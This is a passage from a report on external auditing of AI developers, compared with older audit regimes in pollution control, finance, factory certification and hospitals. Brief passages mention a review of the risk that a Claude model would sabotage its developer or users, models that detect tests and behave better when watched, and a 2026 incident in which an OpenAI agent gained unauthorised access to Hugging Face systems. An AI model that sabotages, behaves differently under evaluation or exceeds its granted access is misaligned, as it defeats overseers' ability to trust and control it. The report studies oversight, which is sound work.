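Public naming probably worked so well partly because the defect was easy to understand and fairly cheap to fix. The researchers could also test the software without the companies' help, and anyone could repeat the test. Few of these conditions applied to Facebook's housing advertisements, which may help explain why Meta took nearly six years to agree to a new system. Not every company named in a critical paper can be expected to respond within seven months. Newer work such as *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, still cites *Actionable Auditing*.

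### Outside reviews of frontier developers

Developers of the most capable models have begun to let outsiders comment on their safety work before or soon after a release. In 2025 OpenAI trained versions of its gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could do with the models once the weights were public. It asked outside experts, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. OpenAI listed in the models' documentation which recommendations it had adopted and which it had not. Although OpenAI wrote this record itself, it is a better account of what a review changed than most audits provide.

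In October 2025 METR also reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would sabotage the company or its users. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with some of the evidence and arguments behind that conclusion. Readers learned more from the review than they would have from a simple endorsement, because they could see which parts of Anthropic's case a knowledgeable critic found weak.

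These reviews were not full external audits, because the developers invited the reviewers and chose what to show them, and neither review applied criteria set by an outside body. Such reviews are also unusual. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. These assessors generally can't tell readers exactly how the company ran its own tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results.

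Reviewers and companies still disagree about redactions. Under Dario Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". His criticism goes too far, since a report that explained how to steal a model would be dangerous to publish in full. Lilian Edwards made the more practical criticism that decisions about redactions will be political and commercial, not technical. An outside arbitrator could help, but only if Anthropic agreed to accept decisions against it.

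Chiodo also thinks that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because auditors can't examine work that none of them understands. A small non-profit reviewing a company with thousands of employees will struggle to meet this standard. It could still do useful work on one well-defined subject, as METR did with sabotage, as long as nobody presents the result as a review of the whole company.

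### Whether companies kept their promises

In 2023, fifteen companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release and protecting model weights from theft. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Scores were especially low for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

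The scores measure disclosure, so they don't directly show which companies kept their promises. A company with excellent security might say little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves, while another might publish a reassuring policy that its engineers ignore. Someone would have to examine the controls inside each company to tell the two apart. Still, a company that discloses nothing about a public promise it made has given outsiders no reason to think it kept that promise.

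These commitments are also a useful precedent for the White House accord of September 2026. Under the voluntary arrangement, some companies disclosed a great deal while others disclosed almost nothing, and the public had no way to hold those companies accountable.

### The incident at Hugging Face

In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe intrusions of this general kind as a once hypothetical risk that is now documented.

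Whatever controls OpenAI had in place did not stop the agent from getting in. The incident happened before the companies signed the White House accord and well before the first audits under Illinois's SB 315, which start in 2028, so neither can be credited or blamed for how OpenAI handled it.

To judge whether any layer helped, we would need to know who noticed the intrusion first and what alerted them. If OpenAI's staff noticed it in their own logs, internal monitoring worked, though late. If Hugging Face noticed it, the warning came from evidence that OpenAI did not control. Decision records could still be useful afterwards if they showed who had given the agent its access and what risks they had considered. An external auditor should ask for those records even if the company has published an explanation.

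### What researchers have measured

These efforts have produced very different kinds of evidence.

| | Documents produced | Defects found | Systems changed | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Local Law 144 | 116 audits found by late 2024 | 53% of audits had a ratio below 0.8 | Reports of employers dropping tools; no measure of fairer ones | Enforcement rare up to mid-2025 |
| Digital Services Act | Yearly reports | Auditors record breaches in their opinions | *Beyond the Checkbox* examined methods, not corrections | X fined, in a case that predated the audits |
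| *Gender Shades* and its follow-up | Two published studies | Large gaps in error rates | Error rates fell at all three named companies | None; the researchers had no such power |
| Reviews of frontier developers | Individual published reviews | Weaknesses in evidence and arguments | OpenAI adopted some recommendations | None; the reviewers had no such power |

Research on Local Law 144 mostly counts documents, probably because they are the easiest outcome to count. Defects are harder to measure, because a rise in findings could mean that systems got worse or that auditors got better at finding problems. *Actionable Auditing* is the only one of these studies to measure the same systems before and after an audit, but it doesn't show whether the people who used the software, or whose faces it analyzed, were better off.

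None of these studies tests all the layers together. Local Law 144 requires an audit by an independent external auditor, but it does not require decision records, an internal audit or accreditation of the auditor. The AstraZeneca study followed one company through one audit, which tested no models. The Digital Services Act comes closest to combining the layers, because the largest platforms must keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years and have both an internal compliance function and an external auditor. But these rules apply to all the largest platforms at once, so researchers have no similar platforms without the layers for comparison.

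Illinois won't solve this problem in 2028, because its law will cover only a handful of companies. New York could run a more informative experiment, at least on enforcement. The city could choose 200 employers at random from those that use hiring tools, examine half of them thoroughly, and order corrections where other laws allow it. A year later, it could have the same auditors test the tools at all 200. If impact ratios had improved no more at the examined employers than at the others, the city would know that its inspections were producing paperwork without making hiring fairer.

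## Results from older audit systems

Nobody has compared AI companies that have all four layers with similar companies that have none. But auditors have checked accounts, factories and hospitals for decades, and in a few cases researchers have changed the rules for some auditors and not others. These older systems are the best available test of the layered design. Finance has a version of every layer: bookkeepers record transactions, internal auditors check the controls, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a public body inspects the outside firm.

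Chimney emissions are much easier to measure than a chatbot's behavior, so good results from older audit systems may not carry over to AI. The bad results are more worrying because they mostly come from who hires the auditor and what the auditor can see, and AI companies have largely copied those arrangements.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The written rules were strict. The regulator certified audit teams and reassessed them every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

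Gujarat had external audit, a form of accreditation and compulsory rotation, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 473 factories either to stay in the old audit system or to join a new one.

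| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees; in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories in the old system, whose auditors did not expect this. The auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, and that 73% were just under it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The rechecks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29%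 of readings as compliant.

In the new system, the rate of false reports was about 80% lower, at roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired them, so the improvement can't just be due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

Factories also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mostly because of cleaner water. But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and they were the most likely to be punished if an audit was accurate. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases when the factory was more than ten times over a limit, but in under 10% when it was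 less than 1.5 times over.

Honest audits reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. Gujarat's manufacturers had called their audit programme useless because the regulator had never done anything with the reports (Harvard Kennedy School, 2016). In 2010, during the experiment, the state's High Court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to use them. The order may have made factories in the new system take accurate reports more seriously than they would have a few years earlier. New York's hiring law attaches no consequence to a bad ratio, so better auditors alone would probably do little for it.

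The experiment has other limits. The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they can't tell which ones mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. A few very dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference in emissions. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to as little as 0.11 standard deviations. They also warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

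According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat expanded random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015, using software so that neither the regulator nor the auditors can choose who audits a factory. J-PAL, a research network that the researchers belong to, does not report whether audits stayed accurate after the expansion.

Sending more inspectors worked less well. In a companion experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the same regulator doubled its inspections of randomly chosen factories, and compliance improved only slightly. The regulator was already visiting the factories it expected to be dirtiest, in some cases ten times a year. Simulations in the paper suggest that these targeted inspections reduce pollution about three times as much as random ones. However, the regulator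 had poor information about pollution, and accurate audits could help it decide where to send its inspectors.

### Financial audit before and after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships it had set up. Its external auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit, so one firm worked on both layers. When one of Andersen's own experts objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took the expert off the account.

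The layer of oversight above Andersen also failed. Large audit firms at the time reviewed each other, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review only weeks after Enron's bankruptcy. Any system in which auditors review each other could fail in the same way.

In 2002, internal auditors at WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen also audited, found $3.8 billion of false accounting entries that Andersen had missed. The finance chief asked Cynthia Cooper, who led the team, to postpone the work, but she went to the head of the board's audit committee. That would have been much harder if internal audit had answered only to the finance chief.

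Larger studies also suggest that internal audit adds something to external audit. *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) found fewer signs of manipulated profits at companies with better internal audit. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2015) found less misconduct by managers at such companies, after allowing for the quality of the board and the external auditor. Neither study was an experiment, so the results may instead reflect honest managers' greater willingness to pay for good internal auditors.

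After Enron, Congress replaced audit firms' reviews of each other with inspections by the PCAOB. The effect is hard to measure within the United States because the inspections reached every auditor of listed companies and began alongside other reforms. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) instead compares foreign auditors whose clients sell shares in America. Some of these auditors can be inspected, while others cannot because their governments do not allow it. Before inspections began, there was no observable difference between the two groups. Afterwards, the auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weak financial controls. The difference appeared whether or not the auditors' country had its own audit regulator.

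Other research suggests that the audits themselves improved, and that the increase in warnings was not just due to more nervous auditors. Shroff, in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, builds on the finding that inspections also led to better accounts at foreign companies outside the PCAOB's authority, as long as they shared an auditor with companies inside it. Auditors therefore seem to have changed how they worked in general, not only on audits that could be inspected.

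Even in finance, researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, Zhang and Gunny use three substitutes: unusual accounting adjustments, later corrections to the accounts, and warnings that a company may fail. The PCAOB's own findings assess the audit team's work, and Aobdia explains that inspectors can fault that work even when the client's accounts are clean.

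The best-known measure of the largest firms' performance is the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies. At the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), that share was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. According to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026), PCAOB staff also reported in October 2026 that a broad range of firms had continued to improve.

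George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he estimates that the Big Four's latest improvement had a 1 in 14,000 probability of occurring by chance. Something must have changed, but it could have been the inspectors rather than the audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private before the PCAOB publishes them. Kramer admits that any explanation is speculative, because the law keeps this process confidential.

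A simple check would be to publish how many draft findings the board removed and why. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether auditors have improved or inspectors have become more lenient. The PCAOB-style overseer that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends for AI would face the same problem. The PCAOB's chair plans further changes to inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

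### Certificates for factories, implants and hospitals

In September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Locked doors and barred windows trapped many of them. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification body RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. RINA issued the certificate after a local firm inspected the factory. An American accreditation body had approved RINA for this work, but it was two steps removed from the local inspectors. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire. No auditor could have predicted the arson, but a fire-safety inspection is meant to find blocked exits.

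*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses nearly 17,000 factory audits to examine what affects the number of violations auditors report. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when someone on the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team was less trained or experienced, and when all its members were men. The researchers did not assign auditors at random, so some of the factories with fewer reported violations may really have had fewer. But the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, and the result on repeat visits supports replacing individual auditors from time to time.

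Auditors' findings can depend on their schedule. In a study of food-safety inspections, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors cited fewer violations later in their working day, and more just after visiting a badly run business. Fatigue also affects the people who read transcripts and interview engineers in an AI audit, though not the automated tests.

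The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, but never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical-grade silicone for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors found the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

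The court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to visit unannounced, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on signs of a problem. An auditor could therefore have followed the rules and still missed the fraud. The EU has since tightened the rules, and notified bodies must now visit unannounced at least once every five years and test product samples.

Hospitals have the longest research record, but the results are disappointing. What hospitals call accreditation is closer to certification. In a 2016 systematic review, *External Inspection of Compliance with Standards for Improved Healthcare Outcomes*, Flodgren and colleagues found only two studies rigorous enough to include. One was a randomised trial at 20 South African hospitals. Those in the accreditation programme complied with many more of its standards than before, while the others hardly changed.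 But the programme had little or no measured effect on the care itself, apart from nurses' opinions of its quality.

In *The Impact of Hospital Accreditation on the Quality of Healthcare*, Hussein and colleagues (2021) reviewed 76 studies, including weaker ones. Accredited hospitals had better safety culture and shorter stays, but accreditation was not linked to patient satisfaction or readmissions, and results on deaths and infections conflicted. Accreditation seems to improve what assessors look at, but it is unclear whether patients benefit.

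*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted while assessors were in the building with patients admitted in the weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of patients admitted during the visits had died, compared with 7.21% of the others, or about one fewer death per 550 patients. The hospitals didn't know when the assessors would come, so they could not have chosen a good week. Staff apparently worked differently while they were being watched, then went back to normal. An auditor faces the same problem with an AI model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use.

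### Rituals, decoupling and entrenchment

The accounting scholar Michael Power offered a general explanation for such results in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself, and that organisations then reorganise themselves to produce the evidence auditors want. The audit reassures outsiders even if nothing has improved. When it fails, people usually demand more auditing rather than ask whether auditing was the right remedy. The South African hospitals fit this description well.

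Sociologists have a related theory called decoupling. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them, then keep them separate from daily work so that they don't interfere with it. In a criminal example, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before TÜV Rheinland's visits.

The two theories imply different remedies. If staff ignore the written procedures, an unannounced visit can reveal it. But if the organisation has sincerely rebuilt its work around a poor measure, the visit will only confirm that it is doing well on that measure. Someone has to examine the outcome the measure was supposed to represent.

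The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects on political grounds that audits, impact assessments and data access are "procedural (rather than substantive)", so large companies can absorb them as a cost of doing business. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have published their own auditing tools, which helps them influence what counts as an audit. Legislators designing audits may also neglect stronger measures, such as clear prohibitions or limits on a company's power. AI Now also objects that audits leave much of the work to researchers and the communities harmed by AI. In 2023, its managing director at the time, Sarah Myers West, said that audits rely on "under-resourced third parties" to police huge companies.

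An unreliable audit can be worse than none. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Mökander warns that claiming a system has passed an audit may create a false sense of security if nobody can verify the claim. Ali Enterprises' certification could have had that effect on both its workers and the brands that bought its clothes.

However, the Gujarat experiment is strong evidence against the idea that auditing is bound to become a ritual. The same audit firms, measuring the same pollutants, made up fewer numbers once the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them and their work was rechecked. There is also good evidence from California, where the state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found 9.4% fewer injuries at these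 workplaces than at similar ones the agency hadn't inspected. The inspectors worked for the government and could impose fines.

These successes don't answer AI Now's main objection. An honest auditor in Gujarat could show that a factory was over the pollution limit, but not that the limit was right or that the factory should be next to a river. Experiments on auditors' pay also can't test whether audits distract legislators from stronger laws, because that depends on politics.

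AI Now does not oppose every kind of inspection. It contrasts broad audits with regulators' investigations that had a narrow purpose and a clear legal standard, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithms. It also thinks there may be more promise in making companies disclose who makes decisions about their algorithms and how, which is close to publishing decision records. The older evidence supports AI Now on the value of clear standards, because auditors in Gujarat had legal limits to measure against.

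### Which conditions AI shares

**Agreed measures.** Gujarat's limit for suspended particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the colleges measured the particles the same way the auditors did. If the two readings were far apart, one of them was probably wrong. Some AI audits also use agreed measures, such as the impact ratios for hiring tools or the bank's half-point limit. A regulator could recalculate a random 20% of those from the original data and pay auditors more for accuracy. But two competent teams could disagree about whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, with no accepted way to tell who was right. In that case, a bonus for matching the second team would reward agreement rather than accuracy.

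A factory's emissions can change in the days between an audit and a recheck, but an AI developer can keep an exact copy of the version the auditor tested, so a second auditor can repeat the tests on it. Tests on that copy don't cover later versions, and a dishonest developer could submit one model and sell another, much as PIP did with its silicone. Surprise tests are also harder to carry out on AI than on factory emissions, because newer models can often detect that they are being tested.

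**Repeat inspection.** Rechecking a random sample of audits deters auditors who do many of them. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 18 firms audited more than 160 factories under the new system, so each firm could expect a recheck fairly soon. If six frontier developers each had one audit a year and a regulator rechecked 20% of those audits, the regulator would do about one recheck a year. An auditor with a single client would wait five years on average to be rechecked. With so few audits, the regulator should recheck part of every one. Random sampling suits audits of hiring software much better, because hundreds of employers use it.

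**Liability.** Investors can sue a financial auditor who approves false accounts. *Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?*, which covers 34,559 company-years from 2005 to 2019, reports that lawsuits and inspection findings are each associated with better audits, and that the association with lawsuits is weaker where the regulator applies more pressure. AI auditors have so far had little to fear from lawsuits or inspections. If the same pattern holds for them, introducing even one of the two should improve audits. But courts might have to judge auditors before anyone agrees on what a competent audit includes, and careful firms might avoid the work as a result.

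Random assignment works only if auditors can replace one another. The Gujarat experiment had more willing auditors than it needed, but few teams can examine a frontier model. Finance is a closer comparison because the Big Four audit about 80% of the American stock market by value. Duflo and colleagues think a concentrated market can give auditors stronger reputations to protect, but that American experience shows this is not enough without oversight. They suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning a client's systems takes a long time.

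A shortage of auditors also makes them hard to punish. In 2002, a court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice for destroying Enron documents, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the five largest audit firms had become four. If only three AI auditors were qualified, a regulator would be reluctant to ban one. Smaller penalties would be easier to use, such as barring a firm from one kind of test or, as in Gujarat, paying it less for inaccurate work.
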